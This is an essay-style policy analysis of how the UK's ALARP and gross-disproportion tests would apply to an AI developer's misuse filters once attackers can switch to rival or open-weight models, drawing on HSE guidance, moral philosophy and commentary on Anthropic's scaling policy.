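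Under the Code, open-weight rivals directly affect only a signatory's security obligations. A signatory doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, so a single release by a competitor can remove the obligation. This exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's clause, which required only that a model not be meaningfully different from public ones. A closed rival's poor security doesn't exempt a signatory from the Code's commitment.

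The own-undertaking reading can explain the exemption as well as the total-risk reading can, because a better free model also makes theft of the developer's own weights less dangerous. The Code has no such exemption for misuse filters, which still block harm done through the developer's model even when attackers could download another.

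## The gross disproportion test on each reading

An ALARP judgment is more specific than most clauses in company frameworks, because it weighs the cost of a particular safeguard against the harm it averts. A developer would first check the tolerability limit, apply good practice, and list further measures. It would then work out what each measure would cost, put a value on the deaths each would avert, and compare the ratio of cost to benefit with a disproportion factor, the ratio above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* puts good practice before the limit, but the order doesn't change the result because a business has to satisfy both.

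Many businesses never do the calculation in the later steps. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by the rail regulator ORR, found that only about half the companies it spoke to could give an example of putting figures on the costs and benefits of a safety measure. The rest mostly followed standards, but there are none yet for misuse filters.

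### The tolerability limit, for one source or for all

HSE sets the limit for members of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and for workers at 1 in 1,000. It treats a risk below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, a business must reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE tells its inspectors that above the limit a business must act "almost irrespective of cost". These figures are guidelines, and they rarely affect the outcome of a case because most British industries keep risks well below the limits.

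In the hospital example, attackers cause ten deaths a year among 100,000 exposed patients. The average patient's annual risk is therefore 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. HSE asks for the risk to a hypothetical person among those in most danger, so a developer would also have to consider groups such as intensive-care patients, whose risk may be well above the average.

Suppose the same attacks threaten only 80,000 patients. Before the rival's release, the developer's model exposes each of them to a risk of 1 in 8,000, which is over the limit. The developer would have to add a safeguard or withdraw the model, whatever the cost. Then the rival releases its model and half the attackers move to it. The developer's own-undertaking risk falls to 1 in 16,000, within the limit, although the patients are in as much danger as before.

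If the limit applies to total societal risk, the developer is still over the limit after the rival's release but can no longer get under it alone. With a switching rate of 0.8, its safeguard would lower the total only to about 1 in 8,800, and withdrawing the model would lower it to about 1 in 8,900. So if a developer counts total risk when it values its safeguard, applying the same approach to the limit makes cost irrelevant and compliance impossible.

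HSE's separate limit for accidents with many victims is clearer about what counts as one source. It applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. HSE regards a risk of 50 or more deaths in a single event as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If each of ten AI developers had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to such an event, each would be within the limit, but the chance of at least one event would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

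HSE derived this limit from the combined risk at Canvey Island, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. It took a figure for a whole area and applied it to one activity at a time. It also warns that the figure may not suit very different kinds of risk, and AI is one of those. Anyone setting a limit for AI would need to state whether it covered one developer or all of them.

### Good practice and the list of further measures

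HSE expects a new installation to meet current good practice as a minimum. A business may use a different method if the resulting risk is no greater. Under HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, it may not use such an analysis to undermine good practice or as its only argument that a risk is ALARP.

If HSE recognised misuse filters as good practice for models of a certain ability, a developer would have to install one or achieve equivalent protection before it calculated any ratio. The choice between the two readings would then matter only for measures beyond the filter.

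Beyond good practice, the developer has to consider every further option and adopt all that are reasonably practicable. HSE does not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. But if the best option is grossly disproportionate, the developer still has to consider the others. ORR describes how the train operator Greater Anglia planned to extend platforms and move signals for its new, longer trains. When the forecast cost rose far above the original £20 million or so, the company considered alternatives, including software that opens only the doors beside a platform.

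A developer that rejects an expensive filter would likewise have to consider a simpler one, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, or stricter checks on new customers, because the excessive cost of one safeguard does not justify doing nothing.

### What counts as the cost

Suppose the safeguard in the hospital example costs £30 million a year. HSE would include the cost of installing, running and maintaining it, and any loss of productivity it directly causes. The developer must subtract savings, such as the cost of dealing with incidents that the safeguard prevents. It cannot count the price of a "deluxe" version when a standard one would work as well, and whether it can afford the measure is irrelevant.

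A developer might also try to count the profit it loses when a safeguard slows its model down and customers leave for a rival without the safeguard. HSE does not discuss that loss, but when it subtracts savings from costs, it leaves out gains that depend on the market, such as profits from selling extra output. By the same logic, the developer would have difficulty counting the lost profit.

The yearly cost also depends on how long the safeguard lasts. Before discounting, a filter that takes £40 million to build and £10 million a year to run costs £30 million a year if it lasts two years, but £14 million a year if it lasts ten. A developer that spread the building cost over the life of one model would overstate the yearly cost if later models could use the same filter.

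### The value of preventing a fatality

British officials compare this cost with lives using the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). It is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If the VPF is £2 million, cutting the chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 is worth £20 to an average person. The VPF is not the price of a particular person's life or the compensation due for a death.

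HSE used a VPF of about £1 million in 2001. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 for the human cost and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output. ORR gives a 2024 rail figure of £2,467,000, which the Department for Transport endorsed. The rail industry's safety body has since updated its figure, according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. A round £2 million is slightly below the HSE and ORR figures, so it slightly favours a developer that wants to refuse the safeguard.

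Before multiplying, the developer has to decide which deaths the safeguard averts, and the two readings differ on this. In 2001 HSE applied the narrower reading to the case of rail passengers who switch to cars after a fare rise. It wrote that the rail operator need not consider the effect on overall risk, because the operator does not control the other influences on how people travel and could not in practice work out the effect.

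This is the closest HSE comes to addressing the problem of attackers who switch models, and it favours the own-undertaking reading. One of HSE's reasons would be weaker if a developer had good evidence about what attackers did after being blocked, but the developer would still have no control over the rival's model.

### The ratio before and after the rival's release

The ratio is the safeguard's yearly cost divided by the value of the deaths it averts in a year. With no rival, the safeguard averts nine deaths a year, worth £18 million, so the ratio is 30/18, or about 1.7. After the release, with a switching rate of 0.8, the safeguard averts 4.5 deaths a year on the own-undertaking reading and 0.9 on the total-risk reading.

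| Situation and reading | Value of deaths averted per year | Ratio | Result at a factor of 10 | Result at a factor of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival, either reading | £18 million | 1.7 | Install | Install |
| Rival, own-undertaking reading | £9 million | 3.3 | Install | May refuse |
| Rival, total-risk reading | £1.8 million | 16.7 | May refuse | May refuse |

At a disproportion factor of ten, the own-undertaking reading requires the developer to install the safeguard, while the total-risk reading allows the developer to refuse it. The rival's release still doubles the ratio of cost to benefit on the own-undertaking reading, because the developer pays the same £30 million to stop half as much misuse. If the developer's ordinary customers also left, the safeguard might cost less to run and the ratio would rise by less.

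If the disproportion factor is ten, a developer could refuse the measure even on the own-undertaking reading once its share of the misuse fell below one sixth. Seven developers with equal shares, each facing the full £30 million cost, could therefore all refuse.

After the rival's release, the total-risk reading lets the developer refuse the £30 million safeguard at a factor of ten, but it can still require a cheaper measure. Suppose a simple filter costs £6 million a year and blocks 60% of the harm done through the developer's model. The filter averts three deaths on the own-undertaking reading and 0.6 on the total-risk reading. The ratios of cost to benefit are 1 and 5, both below ten, so both readings require the filter.

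### Which disproportion factor applies

HSE's withdrawn circular gave a disproportion factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable level. At the tolerability limit, the factor was at least 10. Between those levels, inspectors had to use professional judgment.

Some companies use a single ratio for all decisions. ORR found that Transport for London typically treats a cost more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, and that ScotRail used the same ratio after a fatal derailment at Carmont. Most of the companies ORR spoke to decided case by case.

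Under the own-undertaking reading, the developer may refuse the £30 million safeguard at any factor below 3.3. At a factor of 3, the outcome depends on which VPF is used. Replacing the round £2 million with HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 lowers the ratio from 3.3 to 2.9, so the developer must install the safeguard. Under the total-risk reading, the same change lowers the ratio only to 14.7, so the developer may still refuse at a factor of ten.

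The choice of reading may affect the disproportion factor as well as the deaths averted. With 100,000 patients exposed, total societal risk stays at the limit of 1 in 10,000 after the rival's release, which suggests a factor of at least ten. The developer's own-undertaking risk falls to 1 in 20,000, so the factor on that reading might be somewhat lower. But that risk is still much closer to the limit than to 1 in a million, so a factor below 3.3 would be hard to defend.

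The factor also depends on how many people share the danger. If the same attacks threatened ten million patients and still killed ten a year, each patient's total risk would be one in a million. A factor of 1 or 2 might then apply, and both readings would allow the developer to refuse after the rival's release, although just as many people would die. HSE tells inspectors to separately consider the danger of many deaths in one event, and to require a measure if either that danger or the individual risk justifies it. This would strengthen the case for a measure if one attack could disable many hospitals, but less so if the deaths were scattered through the year.

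### How much switching changes the result

Write C for the safeguard's yearly cost, V for the value of a death averted and F for the disproportion factor. Hqb is the harm the safeguard blocks, 4.5 deaths a year. On the own-undertaking reading, the ratio is

R = C / (V × Hqb) = 30 / (2 × 4.5) = 3.3

On the total-risk reading, only the fraction 1 − s of the blocked harm counts as averted, so the ratio is R/(1 − s). The developer may refuse the safeguard when this exceeds F, which means when

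s > 1 − R/F

The result changes at a switching rate of two thirds if the factor F is 10, and at one third if F is 5. If F is below 3.3, the right-hand side is negative, so the developer may refuse even if no blocked attacker switches. If F is 20, the switching rate has to exceed five sixths, so the example's rate of 0.8 is too low. F can exceed 10 because the circular's ten was a minimum for risks at the limit.

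*The Green Book 2026*, the Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, recommends calculating thresholds of this kind. It uses the term "switching value" for the point at which a change in one assumption reverses the result; the term is unrelated to attackers changing models. HSE also wants businesses to test how their results depend on uncertain assumptions, especially when they are trying to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable.

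The developer bears the burden of proof, so at a factor of ten it would have to show that the switching rate is probably above two thirds. Without useful evidence about the rate, it would have to install the safeguard even on the total-risk reading.

A developer could also mislead itself by averaging ratios, which gives too much weight to cases in which the safeguard achieves little. Suppose the switching rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. The ratios are then 5.6 and 33.3, and their average is 19.4, which exceeds a factor of ten and so seems to justify refusing the safeguard. But the safeguard averts 2.7 deaths in the first case and 0.45 in the second, an average of 1.575. Dividing the £30 million cost by the value of that average benefit gives a ratio of 9.5, which is below ten, so the developer has to install the safeguard.

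The other inputs can matter more than the switching rate. HSE notes that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If attackers caused 100 deaths a year instead of ten, the ratios after the rival's release would be 0.33 for own-undertaking risk and 1.7 for total risk, and both readings would require the safeguard at a disproportion factor of ten. If attackers caused only one death a year, the ratios would be 33 and 167, and both readings would allow the developer to refuse it. Spreading the cost of building a reusable filter over ten years has a smaller effect, but it would still cut the total-risk ratio from 16.7 to 7.8, so that reading would then require the safeguard.

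Safety managers also have to ask whether a measure works. Godfrey and Hines (2026), in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, describe how Network Rail reconsidered changes to train-protection equipment after a collision near Salisbury. It decided that the changes were not reasonably practicable and would not deal with the poor grip between wheels and rails that investigators had identified. A filter that leaves attackers free to use another model is different, because it does stop misuse of the developer's model, whereas the railway changes would have failed to control a danger on Network Rail's own tracks.

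### Where pricing deaths breaks down

These calculations are reasonable for ten deaths a year, but much less so for a biological weapon that could kill millions. The VPF measures what people would pay for small changes in risk. If a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth £20 to each person, a reduction of 1 in 10 is worth £200,000 at the same rate, which many people could not pay. Multiplying a VPF of £2 million by ten million deaths gives £20 trillion, but this figure no longer reflects what people have said they would pay.

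The Treasury recognises some of these limits. *The Green Book 2026* states that the VPF is not intended for emergencies or rescues. It also says that the benefits of defence are hard to measure in money, so officials usually compare the costs of different ways of achieving a given aim. An AI developer could similarly look for the cheapest biological safeguards that provide a required level of protection. But someone would first have to choose that level by some means other than the ratio.

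The probabilities are an even greater difficulty. Suppose a filter costs £30 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in a million. It averts ten expected deaths a year, worth £20 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 1.5. If the true reduction is ten times larger, the ratio is 0.15, and if it is ten times smaller, the ratio is 15. Nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted biological attacks to say which estimate is right, and all three leave out the effect of attackers switching models.

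A catastrophe would also do harm that a count of immediate deaths omits, such as the collapse of health services or damage to later generations. HSE acknowledges that officials have no agreed weights for dreaded causes of death or irreversible effects on future people. In 2001 it doubled the VPF for cancer deaths, but doubling the value of preventing each death would not make up for a probability that might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

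When uncertainty is large or the worst case is severe enough, HSE's circular put less weight on the ratio, and inspectors were to expect any measure that looked reasonable at first sight. Analysts can still construct a credible scenario and plan for it, as HSE does when it assumes that a suspected carcinogen causes cancer and controls it accordingly. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a capable attacker will seek the model's help, and to protect the model on that basis.

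This precaution would make it harder for the developer to use the rival's release as an excuse. Where the possible consequences are grave, HSE gives sound engineering and operational practice more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. The claim that blocked attackers would succeed anyway is also an argument about probability, and for biological weapons the developer would have very little evidence to support it.

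## Arguments for each reading

At a disproportion factor of ten, a regulator using the own-undertaking reading would require the developer to install its £30 million safeguard after the rival's release, while one using the total-risk reading would let the developer refuse. The law permits either reading, so the choice depends on the purpose of a safety duty and on how developers would behave once they knew which excuses a regulator accepted.

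### Money spent on a safeguard that saves nobody

The simplest argument for counting total societal risk is that a safeguard is worth paying for only if it saves lives. If every attacker the developer blocks succeeds with a rival's model instead, the developer spends £30 million a year without saving any patients.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows what goes wrong when people count their share of a result instead of the difference they make. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, who can all be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are ready to do this. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share of the rescue is 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten. But the first four can save the miners without help, so a fifth who joins them lets ten people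 die.

The own-undertaking reading has a similar fault, because it counts the safeguard as averting 4.5 deaths when 3.6 of them happen anyway. Spending £30 million on hospital backup systems would do more than twice as much good as the safeguard if it saved two patients a year.

The comparison breaks down because the volunteer who leaves the platform goes on to save ten people, while a developer that wins this argument keeps its £30 million. The ALARP test doesn't require it to pay for hospital backups. Parfit's example would support a rule that let a developer replace its filter with something that saved more lives. It gives much less support to a rule that lets the developer do nothing, although money that stays with customers and shareholders has some value too.

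### Losing ground to less careful developers

A safeguard can weaken a developer's competitive position as well as cost it money. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down alone may fall behind without reducing that risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quote the company's worry that it would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". They agree that this collective-action problem is real.

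An example with accidents shows how a developer's restraint could increase total risk. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots. A careful developer has 40 million of them, and one in a million dies each year after following bad advice. Its rivals have 60 million users, of whom three in a million die. Total deaths are 40 + 180 = 220 a year. A new safeguard would halve the careful developer's rate, but it slows the product down and 10 million users leave for rivals. The developer's own-undertaking risk falls from 40 deaths to 15, but deaths among its rivals' users rise from 180 to 210, so the total rises to 225. In this example, the safeguard increases total deaths if more than 8 million users leave.

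Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, has defended it on similar grounds. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. A company that looks likely to win is also more persuasive when it proposes that everyone slow down. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous, since doing so would have triggered very burdensome requirements or even a pause. Some future requirements might have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

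These arguments apply to measures that would make a company lose its lead, and not every safeguard would. Anthropic says it adopted its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, and it has kept them. A developer that wants to refuse a misuse filter on these grounds would have to show that the filter itself, not safety work in general, would drive away enough users or researchers to matter.

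Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same case, even if it is wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" for safety and then decides for itself whether its argument is strong. He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

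One developer's restraint can also lead others to adopt similar safeguards. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since added similar filters against biological weapons. If one developer's safeguard makes a rival's more likely, an estimate based only on the switching rate understates how much it reduces total risk. The evidence is mixed, because Anthropic also says that governments moved slowly and that the consensus it had hoped for on AI risks mostly did not form.

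Williams and Freund fear that imitation could also do harm, because other companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything extra in return. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was doing in March 2026. On balance, they came to view the new policy more favourably, because it makes Anthropic publish more about its risks and safety goals, and because they think being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep.

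### What victims care about

People want to know how likely they are to be killed, and total societal risk measures that. If a patient dies because ransomware has shut down an intensive-care unit, the harm to the patient is the same whichever model the attacker used. Own-undertaking figures can hide the total risk, as when ten developers each stay under a limit that their combined risk exceeds.

But an interest in total risk doesn't support the developer's conclusion. Patients who cared only about their overall danger would favour whichever rule reduced it over the years, and a rule that excuses each developer because of the others may keep it high. If no rule can reach one of the developers, patients may well prefer that the other spend its money on something more useful than a filter. But they would want a regulator that can reach both to bind both.

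### When each developer can point to another

Suppose two developers have no safeguards, each is used by half the attackers, and attackers blocked by one can switch freely to the other. A safeguard at only one developer prevents no deaths, while safeguards at both prevent 8.1 of the ten deaths a year. On the total-risk reading, each developer can refuse to add a safeguard because the other has none, so ten people die every year without either developer breaching its duty.

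Anyone who wants to reduce total risk should find this result awkward. If one company owned both models, the two safeguards would cost it £60 million a year and avert 8.1 deaths, worth £16.2 million. The cost is 3.7 times the benefit, which is below the factor of ten, so the company would have to install both safeguards. Two separate companies with the same models, attackers and victims would not have to install either.

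A defender of the total-risk reading can answer that this is a coordination failure, and that the remedy is to coordinate. If A installs a safeguard and B never does, A pays £30 million a year for nothing, even if it seems fair that both should pay. This answer is good when the rival will never change, but weaker when both developers would be willing to act together, because under the total-risk reading neither has a duty to go first. On the own-undertaking reading, each safeguard counts as averting 4.5 deaths, at a ratio of 3.3, so both developers have to act at once. The regulator can enforce this without knowing anything about switching.

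### A standard that keeps falling

Williams and colleagues warn that comparing companies with their competitors lets the least responsible one set the industry's baseline. If one company drops a safeguard, the others follow to avoid a disadvantage.

Marginal reasoning need not lower safety standards. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. Those laboratories are strictly regulated, so the argument affects who may do the work but not how safely they must do it, whereas frontier AI developers have no comparable minimum standard.

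Standards can also fall gradually. Suppose developers may relax a safeguard whenever this raises total risk by less than 5%, and ten developers in turn each raise it by 4%. Each decision is allowed, but together they raise deaths from 10 to 14.8 a year (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48).

Parfit gives an example of the same mistake. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the current to a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, yet together the torturers cause severe pain. In another case, engineers ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each of a reactor's thousand components had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 31%.

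The accumulation objection is to ignoring small increases, which a developer can avoid while still counting total risk. A 4% rise on ten deaths a year is 0.4 deaths, valued at £800,000. At a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to spend up to £8 million a year to prevent it. ALARP has no exemption for increases that a company considers too small to matter. Accumulation is therefore a strong argument against clauses with such an exemption, but a weaker one against the total-risk reading. It doesn't address the case of developers A and B, whose marginal contributions are zero.

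### What a developer can know and control

It seems reasonable to base a legal duty on what the duty holder can learn about and influence. A developer can test its own model with and without a filter, read its own logs, and change its safeguards tomorrow. It knows much less about its rivals' models and has no power over them. It also has a motive to make biased guesses about them. Williams and Freund point out that a promise to pause with an exception for competitors would tempt Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

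However, a developer may sometimes have good evidence that most of its banned users now run a particular open-weight model. Ignoring this evidence would be odd, particularly if it suggested that a filter was driving attackers to a more dangerous model and increasing deaths. The developer controls its filter, so it can hardly disclaim responsibility for all of the filter's effects. Lack of knowledge justifies making the developer prove its case, as section 40 of the 1974 Act already does, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude the rival's model from the judgment altogether.

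### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have discussed the developer's excuse for decades, usually with more sinister examples than AI development. Glover (1975) thinks it is very hard to challenge for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover's essay, gives the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. A chemist would prefer that nobody did the work but reasons that if one person turns the job down, someone else will take it.

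Glover accepts that an act's consequences can't make it wrong if it truly makes no difference, but he thinks people claim far too easily that their acts make no difference. In his example, a hundred bandits visit a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet the bandits leave with all 10,000, and each has taken as many beans as one plate held. Glover concludes that each bandit does a fraction of the total harm rather than none.

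The beans example fits accidents, where each developer's users add to the total, but it fits A and B poorly because a second unguarded model adds nothing once the first is available to every attacker. Their position is closer to that of voters in an election that one side has already won, a case Glover treats separately. On Glover's view, B's excuse may therefore be sound if the facts are exactly as B describes them.

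Two of Glover's other points count against B. The first is that an act can start a spiral. A political party that loses some voters looks less likely to win and then loses more, so a vote that seems pointless may still matter. Likewise, B's decision to drop a safeguard makes a difference if it makes a third developer more likely to do the same. The second is that withdrawing from a shared effort can be unfair to the others. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote adds no work for other voters. If A and B both have safeguards and B removes its own, B is like the person who stops pushing, because A's £30 million a year no longer protects anyone.

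Glover also foresaw that if everyone believed harmful acts are permissible when they make no difference, many would find bad arguments that their own acts made none. He therefore considers whether only a few people should know the idea. A regulator doesn't have that option, because developers must know the rules they have to follow. So someone who agrees with Glover about single acts has a good reason to want a public rule stricter than the moral theory behind it.

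Many people who think they make no difference don't know whether they do. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Only one purchase in 25 triggers a new order, and the rest don't change how many chickens suffer on farms. A customer who can't tell which purchase is the trigger has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which averages to one more chicken per purchase. Kagan would condemn the purchase for this expected effect, even though it will probably have no actual effect.

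The same reasoning applies if A doesn't know what B will do. If p is the chance that B will have a safeguard once A has installed one, then on the total-risk reading A's safeguard averts an average of 8.1p deaths a year. The safeguard costs £30 million a year and each death averted is valued at £2 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 30/(16.2p), which is below ten when p is more than about 0.19. A would have to install its safeguard even if it thought there was only a one in five chance that B would have one too.

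Kagan also describes a counter with a light that stays green while a purchase cannot trigger an order. A customer who sees the green light knows that buying a chicken does no harm, so the argument from expected effects no longer applies. A is in the same position if it is certain that B will never have a safeguard. Kagan doesn't address such cases by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, because that question isn't about the act's own consequences. He also doesn't rely on duties that belong to groups, because it is unclear how an individual member inherits them.

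### Two gunmen and one victim

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit proposes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the victim dies, but Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

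On this view, A and B both act wrongly when they release unguarded models, even if each is certain what the other will do. The 1984 book is less demanding about joint rescues, since Parfit holds there that people ought to contribute when they believe that enough others will too. By that standard, A would have to install a safeguard if it expected B to do the same, but might not have to if it expected to be the only one. So the answer depends on whether running an unguarded model is more like firing a shot or failing to join a rescue. Under a duty not to expose people to risks through one's own business, it is more like firing a shot.

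The developer in the opening case might prefer to cite another of Parfit's examples. X poisons a man, who will die painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life in the only way possible, by an act that kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit says that Y acts rightly and that X alone is to blame, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him. A developer that dropped its filter only because a rival had none could claim to be in Y's position. But Y saves a life, whereas the developer mostly avoids expense and inconvenience. The comparison also fails if each developer would install a safeguard as soon as the other did. Either could then end the harm by going first, so neither can truthfully claim to make no difference.

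In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew his earlier appeal to what groups together do and argued that it is enough to judge each act by its expected results. He pictures outcomes as a landscape, with better ones on higher ground, and considers two people who can improve matters only by acting together. If nothing is lost when one of them tries alone, they are in a flat valley, and each should try if there is the slightest chance that the other will. If trying alone makes things worse, they are on a low peak, and each has to estimate what the other will do.

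A safeguard that costs £30 million a year puts A and B on a low peak, and on Parfit's later view they should return to the estimate of p. He adds that if the two gunmen had agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because the agreement made the other more likely to shoot. Developers that publish policies allowing them to lower their safeguards if others do should consider whether those policies make others more likely to lower theirs.

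Glover, Kagan and the later Parfit would therefore all favor the total-risk reading when a developer would have to pay for a safeguard it knows to be useless. They offer little support to a developer that only suspects the safeguard is useless. Only Parfit in 1984 clearly condemns a developer for skipping a safeguard it is certain is useless, and he later abandoned that argument.

### Positions between the two readings

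Several compromises try to keep the discipline of the own-undertaking reading while also accounting for total societal risk. The table shows how each applies to A when B has no safeguard, with the same costs and values as before.

| How to value A's safeguard | Deaths averted per year | Ratio of cost to benefit | Result at a factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own-undertaking risk | 4.5 | 3.3 | Install |
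| Total risk, B certain never to have a safeguard | 0 | No benefit | May refuse |
| Total risk, even chance that B will have one | 4.05 | 3.7 | Install |
| Against a fixed baseline of 2021 | 9 | 1.7 | Install |
| As if both developers adopted it | 8.1, from two safeguards | 3.7 | Install |

One compromise is to divide the responsibility, as radiation law does with constraints on each source and a limit on the total. The developer is responsible for its own-undertaking risk, and a regulator monitors total societal risk. Each then handles the risk it can best assess, and neither A nor B can use the other as an excuse. But no regulator yet monitors the total for AI. Until one does, A might have to pay for a useless safeguard while nobody deals with B. A regulator could reduce that waste by letting developers apply for an exemption, with evidence about where blocked attackers go. The company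 that would save money would then not be making the decision itself, and the regulator making it could also act against B.

A fixed historical baseline leaves the rival's model out of the comparison. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to judge increases in risk against "appropriate base cases", which leaves open what counts as appropriate. The attackers in the hospital example could not have caused these deaths without AI, so measured against the tools of 2021, A's model adds all ten deaths and its safeguard averts nine. The same is true of B's model and safeguard. The two safeguards then seem to avert 18 deaths, although the example involves only ten. A fixed baseline therefore exaggerates what a safeguard achieves in today's market.

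A developer could also publish both figures. A would report that attackers cause five deaths a year through its model, and that withdrawing the model would prevent none of them. Readers could see that B is the only reason the second figure is low. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's Risk Reports partly because the reports let the company say that risk across the industry is too high even when it goes ahead. But they note that Anthropic still largely judges itself. Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the policy stops a release, regardless of what Anthropic reports. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model. Publishing both figures also doesn't settle which one a developer should weigh against the cost.

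In the last row of the table, a safeguard is valued as if all comparable developers adopted it. This approach fits the structure of the problem best, because neither A nor B can use the other's bad behaviour as an excuse. It also avoids crediting a filter with results that cooperation couldn't produce. If attackers could all move to an open-weight model that nobody can recall, safeguards would avert nothing even if every developer had them. A could then refuse to add the filter under this test, although the own-undertaking reading would still require it.

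The test resembles the question "what if everyone did it?", and it shares the weakness that Glover found in that question, according to Pomona College: the answer depends on how one describes the act. The act here could be "installing a filter" or "installing a filter although an unguarded rival exists", and someone would also have to decide which developers are comparable. A more practical danger, mentioned in Parfit's draft, is that ignoring what other people will do can be disastrous. A company that always acted as if its rivals were careful could lose money, users and influence to careless rivals.

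Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry partly in response to that danger. thezvi argues that since Anthropic presents the recommendations as what would keep everyone safe, a company that does less is, by Anthropic's own account, doing too little.

### An agreement among developers

Developers could also try to bring about the general adoption that this argument assumes. Parfit describes a joint conditional agreement, in which each party promises to act if all the others promise too. Nobody has to go first, and anyone who stays out prevents the agreement from taking effect. He thought unanimity would be hard to get in large groups, but frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers.

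Under such an agreement, A and B could both adopt safeguards that are each worthless on their own but together avert 8.1 deaths. Much of the collective-action argument would also no longer apply, because a developer that waited until its safeguards were ready would not lose its lead to others who were also waiting. But the parties have to trust one another to keep their promises, and Parfit notes that being able to communicate seldom helps purely self-interested people. The companies that Karnofsky expects to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity may see little reason to sign.

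An agreement about each company's safeguards would also fail to limit total risk. Ten developers meeting the same standard might together pose far more danger than one. In radiation protection terms, the agreement would set a constraint on each source but no limit on the total dose people receive. If one company stayed out, attackers could turn to its model, or to older open-weight models that no agreement can recall.
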